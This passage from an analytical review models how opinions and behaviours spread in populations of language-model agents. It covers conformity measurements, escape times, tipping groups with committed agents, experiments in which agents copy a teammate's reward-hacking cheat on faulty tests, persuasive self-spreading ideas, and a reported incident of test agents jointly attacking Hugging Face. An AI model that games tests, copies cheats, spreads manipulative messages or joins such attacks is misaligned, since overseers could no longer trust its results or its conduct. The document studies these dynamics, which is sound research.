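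Lewis-Sandy checked the finite-size bound on the barrier with a computer proof, but the model uses no data on real users. The paper assumes both the strength of selection and how much shared experience people need before they believe it, using four heavy-tailed distributions for the latter. Its predicted wait for any actual community could therefore be wrong by orders of magnitude.

In the model, people can also adopt an assistant that harms their community. This happens when the audit gives little weight to a harm the community cares about and the assistant is useful enough to individuals. Once everyone uses it, people can no longer discover the problem by comparing it with the rival, and copying alone cannot bring the rival back.

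## Estimating escape times from the measured conformity of language models

Lewis-Sandy had to assume how strongly people respond to one another's experience. With language models, a researcher can measure this by showing an agent what other agents think and asking it to choose between two opinions. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) did this for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, usually in groups of 50 agents. Their measurements give T⁺ and T⁻ at every n, so no copying rule has to be assumed.

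Every agent in a group runs on the same model and holds one of two opinions, such as "gun control" or "gun rights", or "tea" or "coffee". At each update, the researchers pick one agent at random and show it a shuffled list of the other agents' opinions under random names. The agent replies with the opinion it chooses to support. It has no memory of earlier updates, isn't told which opinion it held before, and gets no reward for agreeing.

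### The adoption curve

Call the two opinions A and B, and let x be the share of agents that hold A. De Marzo and colleagues describe the group by m = 2x − 1, which runs from −1 when everyone holds B to 1 when everyone holds A. The adoption curve P(m) is the probability that the chosen agent answers A. For almost every model and pair, they could fit it with

P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]},

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The conformity β sets how steep the curve is. At β = 0, agents ignore each other and answer A half the time. The bias h shifts the curve sideways, and a positive h favours A.

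The conformity β has a critical value of 1. Suppose there is no bias and 60 of 100 agents hold A. At β = 1.5, an agent answers A about 65 per cent of the time, so the majority tends to grow. At β = 0.8, it answers A only about 58 per cent of the time, so the group drifts back towards an even split.

This curve also appears in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of all the others. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, independently arrived at a related model. They recorded about 10,000 groups, typically of 32 agents, that discussed maths problems or political statements for eight rounds over networks of friendly and unfriendly ties. Their fitted model predicted opinion changes on questions left out of the fit, and it placed the groups in the range where conformity outweighs randomness. However, agents with the right answer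 to a maths problem influenced others more than agents with the wrong one, so the number of supporters does not always capture the pressure on an agent. In most of these groups, all agents updated at once, which can change n by many in one step.

De Marzo and colleagues found the same S-shape with five wordings of the prompt and at three settings of the models' sampling randomness. But the fitted β and h varied with the wording, in some cases enough to change whether a group could settle on either opinion or only on one.

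### Two stable states or one

A group is in balance when the share of agents holding A equals the probability of answering A, which means that m = tanh[β(m + h)]. If β is above 1 and the bias is small, this equation has three solutions. Two are stable states, one with mostly A and one with mostly B, and the third is a tipping point between them. A stronger bias moves the tipping point towards the state that the bias opposes, until the two merge and disappear. De Marzo and colleagues derive the bias at which this happens:

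h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. A group has two stable states if β is above 1 and h lies between −h_c and h_c. The limit is 0.14 at β = 1.5, 0.27 at β = 2 and 0.43 at β = 3, so more conformist agents can hold a position against a stronger bias.

Over 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell inside this region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. To test the boundary, the researchers ran 20 random pairs for each of the nine models, ten times per pair, starting with 95 per cent of agents holding the opinion the model was biased against. Groups inside the predicted region tended to stay there, and groups outside it returned to the favoured opinion.

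One pair inside the region for Gemma 3 27B was "gender self-identification" against "biological sex classification". Groups of 50 that started evenly split always moved towards self-identification. When 70 per cent started with biological sex classification, some runs moved towards it and others towards self-identification. When 90 per cent started with it, virtually all runs stayed there. With "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels", the same model returned to renewable energy from every starting point.

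De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it holds the opinion opposite to the one it would choose from an even split. Misalignment is defined here by the model's own bias, so the misaligned opinion need not be harmful or wrong. They say such states can persist indefinitely, which is strictly true only for an infinite group. The boundary h_c does not show how long the states last in a finite group.

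### From the curve to the barrier

For n to rise by one, an update has to pick an agent that holds B, which happens with probability 1 − x, and the agent has to answer A. A fall needs the reverse. The rates are therefore

T⁺ = (1 − x)P and T⁻ = x(1 − P).

*AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025; first released in 2024) gives the same rates for agents without a bias. When a reply names neither opinion, the researchers leave the agent unchanged. If this happens with a tenth of replies at every m, both rates fall by a tenth, which slows the process without changing the barrier.

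These agents do not copy a particular neighbour, and they can choose an opinion that nobody else holds, because P is above 0 even at m = −1 and below 1 even at m = 1. No consensus is therefore permanent, which rules out fixation. The rare event is an escape from one stable state to the other, which Assaf and Meerson call switching and treat separately from fixation.

The action S still comes from the integral of −ln(T⁺/T⁻), as it did for coexistence. For this curve, P/(1 − P) equals exp[2β(m + h)], so

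ln(T⁺/T⁻) = ln[(1 − x)/x] + 2β(2x − 1 + h),

and integrating gives

S(x) = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) + 2βx(1 − x) − 2βhx.

The first two terms are lowest at an even split, because random answers mix the group. The third is highest there, because conformity drives the group away from it. The last tilts the curve towards the favoured opinion. Apart from a constant, S is β times the standard free energy of the Curie–Weiss magnet. *Metastability for Glauber dynamics on the complete graph with coupling disorder* (2021) describes this free energy in the metastable range as a double well, with the two stable states at the bottoms of the wells and the tipping point at the top of the ridge between them.

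Each of the two directions has its own barrier, which runs from the state the group is leaving up to the tipping point. *Reconstructing an epigenetic landscape using a genetic 'pulling' approach* (2019) applies the same integrals to genes that switch between low and high activity.

### A worked example

An agent with β = 1.5 and h = 0.05 answers A about 54 per cent of the time in an evenly split group, a bias that a short test could easily miss. These values of β and h are illustrative and do not come from any particular model or opinion pair.

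The balance equation then gives two stable states, at 94 per cent and 9 per cent A, and a tipping point at 42 per cent. After dropping a constant that cancels, S is −0.874 at 94 per cent, −0.745 at 9 per cent and −0.687 at the tipping point. The barrier is therefore about 0.186 per agent for leaving the favoured state and 0.058 for returning to it. With 50 agents, exp(N × barrier) is about 11,000 for leaving and 18 for returning.

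A formula in *Mesoscopic Biochemical Basis of Isogenetic Inheritance and Canalization* (2012), written for chemical systems that switch between two states, supplies the factor in front of the exponential. For the rates used here, it gives

escape time = 2π/{x₁(1 − x₁) × √[S″(x₁) × |S″(x_u)|]} × exp(N × barrier)

generations, where x₁ is the state the group leaves and x_u is the tipping point. The factor in front is about 24 for leaving the favoured state and 22 for returning, whatever the group size.

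| N | Leaving the favoured state (generations) | Returning to it (generations) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 270,000 | 400 |
| 100 | 3.0 billion | 7,300 |
| 200 | 3.7 × 10¹⁷ | 2.4 million |

For 50 agents, adding up the exact mean times from each n to the next gives 280,000 generations for leaving the favoured opinion and 437 for returning to it, so the formula's estimates are 5 and 8 per cent too low, respectively. If every agent reconsiders its opinion once an hour, a group of 50 stuck on the disfavoured opinion would return in about 18 days on average, and a group of 200 in about 270 years. An experimenter who watched the group of 50 for a few hours could easily conclude, wrongly, that it was stuck for good. The same conclusion about the group of 200 would be right in practice.

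In the favoured state of this example, all 50 agents hold A about 8 per cent of the time. Each period of full agreement lasts half a generation on average before an agent answers B again. An observer who recorded the first moment of full agreement as a takeover would badly misjudge how settled the group was.

In the calculation, an agent responds to the opinions of the whole group, including its own, but the prompt in the experiments lists only the other agents' opinions. Excluding the agent's own opinion shortens the two escape times by about 17 and 6 per cent, about as much as removing one agent from the group.

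Errors in the measured curve matter more. For 50 agents, raising β from 1.5 to 1.6 makes the time to leave the favoured state about nine times longer, and raising h from 0.05 to 0.06 roughly doubles it. Changing the prompt can also change β and h, so an estimate made with one prompt may not hold for agents that read their colleagues' opinions in another format.

### Tipping a group with committed agents

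Someone can move a group deliberately, without waiting for chance, by adding committed agents, which always state the same opinion. De Marzo and colleagues added such agents to groups of 50 regular agents and later removed them. With Gemma 3 27B and the gender pair, 35 committed agents moved the group to the opposite opinion, and it stayed there after they were removed. With the pair of renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 committed agents had only a temporary effect, because the group had only one stable state and returned to it.

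The researchers also raised and lowered the number of committed agents step by step, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back. Groups with two stable states switched at different points on the way up and on the way down. Although the agents have no memory, the state of such a group depends on its history, an effect physicists call hysteresis.

The tipping point can be predicted from β and h. With z committed agents for every regular one, all of them stating opinion s (1 for A, −1 for B), the regular agents respond to a group whose overall opinion m_tot satisfies

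m_tot = tanh[β(m_tot + h)] + z(s − m_tot).

The critical value z_c is the z at which the original stable state merges with the tipping point and disappears. Across the nine models, the observed switches clustered around the predictions, with some scatter among individual pairs. In some cases, fewer than 10 committed agents per 100 regular ones were enough to cause a switch.

In the worked example, moving a group of 50 regular agents away from its favoured opinion takes seven committed agents (z_c = 0.14), and moving it back takes roughly three (z_c ≈ 0.06).

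The barrier falls to zero at z_c, but fewer committed agents also lower it. They have the same effect as reducing the conformity to β/(1 + z) and changing the bias to h(1 + z) + zs. Three agents committed to B almost exactly cancel the bias towards A. The barrier for leaving the favoured state then drops from 0.186 to 0.077, and the mean wait for 50 agents drops from about 280,000 generations to about 1,100. Three agents would therefore usually succeed if they stayed for a few thousand generations, although the formula for z_c gives a minimum of seven.

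Measured tipping points depend on how long the experimenter waits. De Marzo and colleagues gave a group 50 steps to settle after each change in the number of committed agents, which leaves little time for a rare fluctuation. The length of the wait matters less in large populations, because with 10,000 agents even a barrier of 0.01 per agent makes the time until such a fluctuation enormous.

Published estimates of the critical share vary widely. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) cites 25 per cent in experiments with people, 10 to 40 per cent in theoretical models, and 2 to 67 per cent in AI populations. These are shares of the whole population, so seven committed agents alongside 50 regular ones count as 12 per cent. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that the critical share also changes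 with population size before levelling off, and that it can depend heavily on which convention is being overturned. For one pair of words, 3 per cent of a DeepSeek population could overturn one convention, while the reverse change took more than 63 per cent. A strong bias towards one of the words would produce such a difference, so a single critical share for "AI agents" has little meaning.

### How the odds change with group size

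The theory predicts that a larger population is less likely to settle on the less favoured of two conventions. Flint and colleagues' 2025 simulations support this prediction. In them, pairs of agents tried to agree on a word. Each agent remembered its last five interactions and chose a word with the probabilities its model gave for that memory.

For every pair of words on which large populations reached agreement, the less favoured word won less often as the population grew, and eventually it never won. With one pair, GPT-4o agents settled on the favoured word in 63, 72, 98 and 100 per cent of runs at four increasing population sizes. In large populations, runs that ended on the less favoured word also took longer, as expected if the population first had to move against selection. With QwQ-32B agents and one pair of words, chance still affected the outcome in populations of around 10,000.

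The adoption-curve model gives a similar pattern. Suppose a group starts evenly split, with the tipping point slightly on the disfavoured side. It ends up with the disfavoured opinion if early fluctuations carry it past that point, which happens with a probability of about

½ × [1 − erf(√(NΔ))], with Δ ≈ β²h²/[2(β − 1)].

Here Δ is the rise in S from the even split to the tipping point, and its approximation holds when h is small. With β = 1.5 and h = 0.05, the chance is about 23 per cent for 50 agents (21 per cent by the exact sums), 7 per cent for 200 and 0.04 per cent for 1,000. With h = 0.01, it is still about 2 per cent for 10,000 agents. The population size at which randomness stops mattering grows as 1/h², so modest differences in bias could account for much of the range that Flint and colleagues observed.

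Passaro and colleagues ran the same choice probabilities in larger well-mixed populations, which allows a rough check on the formula. For the words "he" and "she", GPT-4o populations of 1,000 settled on "she" in 95 per cent of runs. If Δ is chosen to match that figure, the formula gives "he" about one chance in 8,500 of winning in a population of 5,000. "He" never won in 1,000 runs at that size, which agrees with the prediction. But one pair of words cannot show that the formula has the right shape, because many other curves would fall as fast.

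The comparison has other limits. A single number x does not fully describe the population, because agents in these simulations remember five interactions and each can be in any of 1,365 memory states. The runs also begin with undecided agents, so they test which convention a population adopts first, not how long an established one lasts.

The answers to these two questions can differ greatly. In the worked example, about a fifth of groups of 50 first settle on the disfavoured opinion. Over a very long run, however, a group spends only about 0.2 per cent of its time in that state, because it leaves much faster than it enters.

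Some established conventions have no barrier to escape. Flint and colleagues calculated whether unanimous agreement on each word in a pair would survive a small disturbance in an infinite population. Agreement on either word was stable for all 11 pairs with both GPT-4o and Phi-4, for 8 with QwQ-32B, and for only 2 with Llama 3.1 70B. In most of the other Llama cases, the population would move steadily towards one word, so the speed of the shift depends on the ordinary rates, not on an escape time.

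### Conformity may change with group size

The escape-time formula treats β and h as fixed while N grows, but De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found in an earlier study that, for most models, β fell once the groups became large enough. They tested ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, with arbitrary letters as the two opinions, and swapped the letters at random to remove any bias.

If β falls as group size grows, larger groups can leave their state sooner, which reverses the prediction for a fixed β. Without a bias, the barrier per agent is 0.115 at β = 1.5, 0.024 at β = 1.2 and 0.007 at β = 1.1. Suppose β takes these values in groups of 50, 100 and 200 agents, respectively. N times the barrier is then 5.8, 2.4 and 1.3, so the largest group leaves its state soonest. If β stayed at 1.5, this product would be 23 for the group of 200, and the wait would be billions of times longer.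 If β falls below 1, the two stable states disappear and the group fluctuates around an even split.

The earlier study was mainly about how quickly a group becomes unanimous. Quick unanimity requires β to exceed about ½ ln N, a stricter condition than β > 1, because typical fluctuations must be enough to convert the last dissenters. By this standard, the largest groups that could agree quickly had about 30 agents with Llama 3 70B, 80 with GPT-4o and 1,000 with GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

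Newer measurements do not show a general decline. In the 2026 study, De Marzo and colleagues measured three models in groups of 20 to 500 and found that β stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew, while the bias tended to shrink. Both a higher β and a smaller bias make it harder to leave the disfavoured state. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) instead measures how often GPT-4o mini agents with a private objection go along with the group. This rate stayed between 55 and 65 per cent in groups of 10 to 40, but those group sizes are too small to show much about groups of hundreds.

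Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement with the original prompt on six models. As group size increased, β declined for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B but stayed near 1.9 for DeepSeek's chat model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed the majority so consistently that the fitted β stayed at its ceiling. When Itkin added the number of supporters of each opinion to the prompt, the decline for GPT-4o disappeared. Itkin concludes that the decline had come from the model reading a long list.

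The earlier study argued that weak conformity was not simply a failure to count, because even models with weak conformity could usually name the more common letter in a list of 500. The two findings are compatible if a model can count when asked but does not do so reliably while choosing an opinion. In that case, β depends on how a system presents other agents' behaviour. A dashboard that displays totals could keep a large group in a state that the same agents would soon leave if they had to read through a list.

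Itkin also found that agents recognised a strong majority, 75 per cent or more, at every group size, and that only their response to weak majorities declined. A single β therefore doesn't describe the whole curve, and the barrier should be calculated by summing ln(T⁻/T⁺) over the measured values of P at the intended group size instead of using the tanh formula.

### When an answer is almost certain

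An experimenter can show an agent any mixture of opinions, including mixtures near the tipping point that ordinary logs seldom contain. The number of answers still limits the precision of the estimated escape time. If a researcher collects 200 answers at each of 11 evenly spaced values of m, and β is near 1.5, the standard errors are about 0.06 for β and 0.02 for h. These errors make the time to escape from the favoured state uncertain by a factor of about seven in either direction for 50 agents, and by a factor of more than 2,000 for 200 agents. A forecast for the larger group can give little more than the order of magnitude of the exponent.

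The curve is hardest to measure where P is close to 0 or 1. If none of 200 answers is A, the true probability could be anywhere from zero to 1.5 per cent. At zero, an all-B group never changes, while at 1.5 per cent, a group of 50 produces a new A about three times every four generations.

The barrier depends on the logarithm of P, so small absolute errors near zero also have large effects. Suppose the true P is 0.5 per cent over a tenth of the range of x, between the stable state and the tipping point, but a researcher estimates it as 1.5 per cent. The estimated escape time for 50 agents is too short by a factor of about 240. If the researcher instead records P as zero anywhere between the stable state and the tipping point, the estimated barrier becomes infinite.

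Fitting a tanh curve avoids zeros but assumes that the ends of the curve follow the same formula as the middle, where most of the informative answers lie. A model that answers at random one time in a hundred, regardless of the other agents' opinions, would break that assumption and escape sooner than the fit predicts. For models such as Claude Opus 4.8, whose fitted β is at its ceiling, the data give only a lower limit on the escape time.

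Flint and colleagues reduced the sampling problem by reading the probability of each word directly from the model's output. They checked the method by drawing 1,000 answers from Phi-4 for each of 64 memories. The sampled frequencies differed significantly from the probabilities at the 5 per cent level in four cases, about as many as chance alone would produce, and two of the four had probabilities close to 0 or 1. However, 1,000 answers are too few to reliably distinguish a probability of zero from one of 0.1 per cent. The method also requires access to the model's word probabilities and an answer at a known place in the output, which Flint and colleagues arranged by asking for the choice before the reasons. If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the final word depends on that reasoning, so the researcher has to sample many complete answers.

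## Behaviours that spread without a rare fluctuation

Escape times are long because a population has to pass through values of n at which T⁻ is larger than T⁺. But if a single example is enough to make most agents adopt a behaviour, T⁺ can exceed T⁻ from n = 1 onwards. The action S then falls as soon as the first mutant appears, so there is no barrier to put into an escape-time formula. A behaviour that always earns more than its rival spreads in the same way, but agents may also copy a behaviour that earns them nothing.

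### When one exposure is enough

In most models of disease, every contact carries the same risk, regardless of earlier contacts. In threshold models, which sociologists often use for fads, people adopt a behaviour only after enough exposures. Dodds and Watts (2005), in *A Generalized Model of Social and Biological Contagion*, built a model that includes both. At each step, every individual meets one other at random, and a meeting with a carrier leads to an exposure with probability p. Individuals remember their last T meetings and adopt the behaviour once the exposures they remember reach a personal threshold. P₁ is the share of the population that one exposure would convert, and P₂ is the share that two would convert.

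In the simplest version, individuals drop the behaviour as soon as they remember too few exposures. If the share of carriers is a small number x, it settles where

x ≈ TpP₁x + ½T(T − 1)p²(P₂ − 2P₁)x².

While carriers are rare, the product TpP₁ is the average number of new carriers that one carrier produces before it drops the behaviour. If it is above 1, even a few carriers can start an outbreak. If it is slightly below 1, a few carriers die out, but a large group may persist if two exposures convert more than twice as many people as one (P₂ > 2P₁). This critical mass is like the tipping point in a coordination game. An experimenter therefore needs to measure the effects of one exposure and of two, and how long agents remember exposures, to predict which kind of spread to expect.

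When no critical mass is needed, chance matters mainly at the start. Barbour, Hamza and colleagues (2013) prove this for a broad class of large populations in *Escape from the Boundary in Markov Population Processes*. While carriers are rare, each one passes on the behaviour or loses it independently of the others. If the behaviour survives this stage, its spread follows the infinite-population equation, shifted by a random delay that depends on chance events among the first few carriers. The behaviour takes time proportional to ln N to become common.

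For example, suppose each carrier converts two other agents per generation while carriers are rare, and keeps the behaviour for one generation on average. The behaviour then dies out early with probability 1/2 if it starts with one carrier and 1/32 if it starts with five, whatever the population size. If it survives, the share of carriers grows towards one half. It comes within a tenth of that level after about 6 generations among 100 agents and about 15 among a million. Chance early on shifts these times by only a generation or so.

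Losing the behaviour does require a rare fluctuation. If R is the number of agents a carrier converts before dropping the behaviour, the barrier to losing it is ln R − 1 + 1/R per agent, or 0.19 here. For 100 agents, the WKB estimate of the escape time is about 120 million generations. A behaviour can therefore spread to half a population within a week and then stay almost permanently if nothing else removes it.

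*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents. In its model, R is the number of agents a carrier passes material to before it recovers or is isolated, multiplied by the chance that each recipient adopts the behaviour. If R is below 1, an outbreak reaches 1/(1 − R) agents on average, including the first, so R = 0.8 gives five. Making spontaneous deviations rarer reduces the number of outbreaks but not their size. Wu and colleagues could not estimate R for a running population because they did not measure contact or recovery rates in one.

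### Copying a teammate's cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured the effect of single exposures in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. That total includes each agent once for every round it worked, and about four-fifths of it ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. Their instructions forbade them to write special cases for the test inputs and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents cheated if they made their code pass the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer it expected. Such cheating is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

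When gpt-5.6-luna agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of each teammate's previous submission, labelled accepted or rejected. In the first round the record was empty, yet 133 of 408 agents (33 per cent) cheated. The increase came mainly from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Of 68 single agents given this sentence and an empty record, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who were not given the sentence. A small change in wording can therefore greatly raise the rate at which mutants appear.

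Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats for three models.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first example of cheating raised the share of agents who cheated by 41 to 77 percentage points, and the next two together raised it by only 4 to 10. One example converted more than half the agents of each model, so two could not have converted more than twice as many. This cheat therefore needs no critical mass by Dodds and Watts's criterion, even after subtracting the agents who would have cheated anyway. By contrast, on the tanh curves fitted to agents' opinions, one dissenter among 50 agents has hardly any effect.

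Accepted cheats also spread among the other OpenAI models that Vaid tested and among two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. With a sample of 84, its true copying rate could still be 3 or 4 per cent. But even at 4 per cent, if six other agents each saw a cheat once, an average of 0.24 of them would copy it, and the cheat would soon die out.

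Adoption also depended on how the cheat was presented and who wrote it. When single agents saw a working cheat as anonymous code, cheating rose only from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. In another comparison, agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, and cheats written by the experimenters in 11 of 84. An adoption probability for "one exposure" therefore applies only to a particular format and source.

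### Labels and warnings

Rejecting a cheat after agents had seen it gave limited protection against copying. When Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Removing the labels lowered the number of agents that copied from 81 of 84 to 74, and removing the acceptance sentence lowered it to 68 agents. A note that the test was faulty worked better for some models. It reduced copying from 86 to 44 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 61 to 32 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra, but only from 95 to 81 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna.

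In a further experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, almost always marked as rejected, 59 (34 per cent) also cheated. It is hard to tell how much of this was copying, because the rate is far above the 6 per cent who cheated with an empty record and no acceptance sentence, but about the same as the 33 per cent who cheated in the first team round, when that sentence was present.

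Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, which would explain why the label matters and why they often cited past acceptance in their reasoning. They may also learn from seeing a cheat that the method works when every honest attempt fails, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so the idea of cheating spread without agents copying text exactly.

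Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One chat message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12, and two messages reduced it to 2. When the record already marked the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated after a warning, compared with 20 per cent after the same warning about an unlabelled cheat. An honest agent's note in the record, rather than in chat, had almost no effect (78 of 84 agents cheated, against 81 without it).

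### How much of the first 11 per cent was copying?

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code that failed the faulty test. The remaining 191 agents were free to choose. Nothing in these networks carried an "accepted" label. On the first problem, where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later.

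Copying can explain little of the first 11 per cent, which is about 21 agents per network, because the planted cheater had only six neighbours. Even if all six were free to choose and copied the cheat, they would make up only 3 per cent of the 191. At least 15 of the 21 must therefore have cheated without a cheating neighbour, unless other agents had cheated before that round. The true number is probably higher, because on average one or two of the six neighbours were planted honest agents.

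In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none did when the record was empty. Large teams alone did not cause the cheating, since only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated with an empty record. Much of the first 11 per cent may therefore be a response to honest failure. In the copying models, these agents count as new mutants, and the planted cheater led few others to cheat.

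Copying seems to explain more of the later rise. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. This comparison was not randomised, and the 2 per cent is an average across rounds, with a higher rate in the first. Still, the two rates are consistent with the observed growth. If 11 per cent of the free agents in a randomly linked network cheat, applying these rates round by round gives 20, 28 and then 34 per cent. Vaid found 34 per cent in the random networks and 26 per cent in clustered ones, where an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of one another. Because the 44 and 2 per cent come from the same experiment, the agreement checks the arithmetic but does not independently test the model.

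At these rates, an early cheater would convert about two agents per round. Starting from a single cheater, copying alone would take four or five rounds to produce the 21 cheaters seen after the first round. An analyst who attributed all the first-round cheating to the planted cheat would greatly overestimate how fast cheating spread by copying. In the same calculation, cheating levels off at about 39 per cent, so even unopposed copying would not lead to fixation here. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating was at 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without warnings.

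### When honest work competes with the cheat

In these experiments, honest code could never pass the visible tests. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks where honest code could pass. The researchers trained small open models until the models cheated, then gave other agents k of the cheaters' passing submissions as examples. In a longer chain, each new agent received only passing submissions from the agent before it.

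Let x be the share of cheats among passing submissions. If x is small, an agent sees exactly one cheat among its k examples with probability about kx, and then cheats with probability θ₁. An agent that sees no cheats produces a passing solution with probability u₀. The next share is therefore about

(kθ₁/u₀) × x.

Cheating grows from a small share if kθ₁/u₀ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. With five examples and θ₁ = 0.1, this factor is 1.25 if honest attempts pass 40 per cent of the time and 0.56 if they pass 90 per cent of the time. Cheating can therefore spread on hard tasks and die out on easy ones, even when agents are equally willing to copy it.

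The chains behaved much as the formula suggests. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On tasks that an agent working alone solved at most half the time, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater had left. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, cheating increased, and comments justifying it became more common and more persuasive. Hu and colleagues estimated a factor above 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro when the examples included such comments. The copied material can therefore become more contagious as it spreads. A model with fixed T⁺ and T⁻ does not include this effect.

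The models also ranked differently from those in Vaid's experiments. With five examples of one type of cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 copied it in 74 per cent of submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 16 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 0.2 per cent. GPT-5.5 cheated more often after its first attempt had failed and it had received the error messages, in about 15 per cent of such runs with three examples and 25 per cent with ten. Neither a model's developer nor its first answer reliably predicts how readily it copies.

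### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Fifty-three agents had posted within three hours of the first message, and 76 within six. On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 to over 90 per cent, and early the next day many agents stopped running. These counts are consistent with rapid copying but do not measure its strength. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents who found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

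### Does the copied behaviour last?

Fast copying leads to a lasting takeover only if agents keep the behaviour or pass it to their successors. Vaid tested this by giving agents a second problem with an empty record, and found that the behaviour persisted within one conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 per cent cheated on the second, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty.

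The cheating hardly carried over to a new agent. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent in the control condition. With about 168 agents in each condition, the confidence interval for this 7-point difference runs from about −3 to 17 points, so the notes may have had no effect.

Vaid also reports that all 3,055 agents on the networks' second problem followed the rule. Each agent in the networks worked on only one problem, so this does not show agents dropping the habit when they changed problems. Since 3,055 is a third of the experiment's total of 9,167, four of the twelve networks apparently worked on the second problem from the start. The cheat did not spread there at all, although the planted cheaters' neighbours had roughly 70 chances to copy it over four rounds. The result is not evidence about inheritance, but it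 shows that on some tasks one exposure is not enough.

In both tests of inheritance, the agents started the second problem with an empty record. A team that keeps its record from one task to the next could preserve the behaviour even if every agent forgets it. Hu and colleagues tested such a shared memory by having a cheating agent and a clean one solve a series of new tasks and store their submissions, which the clean agent could consult later. Some models picked up the cheat this way, especially Qwen3-235B and Claude Opus 4.7. In such a system, clearing the memory may do more to stop the behaviour than replacing the agents.

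In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) followed ideas through a chain of agents, wiping the agents' contexts after each meeting. They had used an automated search to design the ideas to persuade agents to pass them on. Agents that had saved an idea in a file that loads into their system prompt passed it on in 55 per cent of their next meetings. The rate was 17 per cent for agents that had saved it in another file, mostly because they never mentioned it again.

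If an idea has probability p of being transmitted at each meeting, it tends to spread when each carrier meets more than 1/p other agents, which is about two when p is 55 per cent and six when p is 17 per cent. These rates are probably high for an ordinary behaviour, because the search selected ideas for their ability to spread. The same methods largely failed on a simulated social network, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found no evidence of very successful spread on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents.

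Some messages also lost their original ideology while agents kept passing them on at about the same rate. For example, a claim about AI rights became a general practice of treating other minds as real. A researcher who counted every agent with a self-spreading message as type A would report a lasting takeover, even though a test for the original belief would show that it had disappeared.

For gpt-5.6-luna, weak inheritance would not end the cheating, because about a third of the agents in the control condition cheated on the second problem anyway. Weak inheritance matters much more for a behaviour that agents seldom discover for themselves. Suppose that each carrier converts two agents per round, as in the early network estimate, so one carrier becomes 16 after four rounds. Fresh agents then take over with only notes. If the notes make an extra 7 per cent of them carriers, about one carrier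 starts the next task, just enough to sustain the behaviour. Within the experiment's margin of error, the number of carriers could be from zero to nearly three. At zero, the behaviour disappears at the first handover, and at nearly three it grows from task to task.

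## Networks, shared records and unequal roles

The formulas for fixation and escape assume that every agent is equally likely to observe every other and that all agents face the same payoffs. Both assumptions often fail for groups of AI agents. A coding agent may read only its own team's files, and a planner may be rewarded for different things than the workers it directs.

### Hubs and the direction of copying

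On a network, an agent can copy only the agents it is linked to, called its neighbours. Much of the theory concerns scale-free networks, where the share of agents with k links falls as k^(−ν), so most agents have few links and a handful of hubs have very many.

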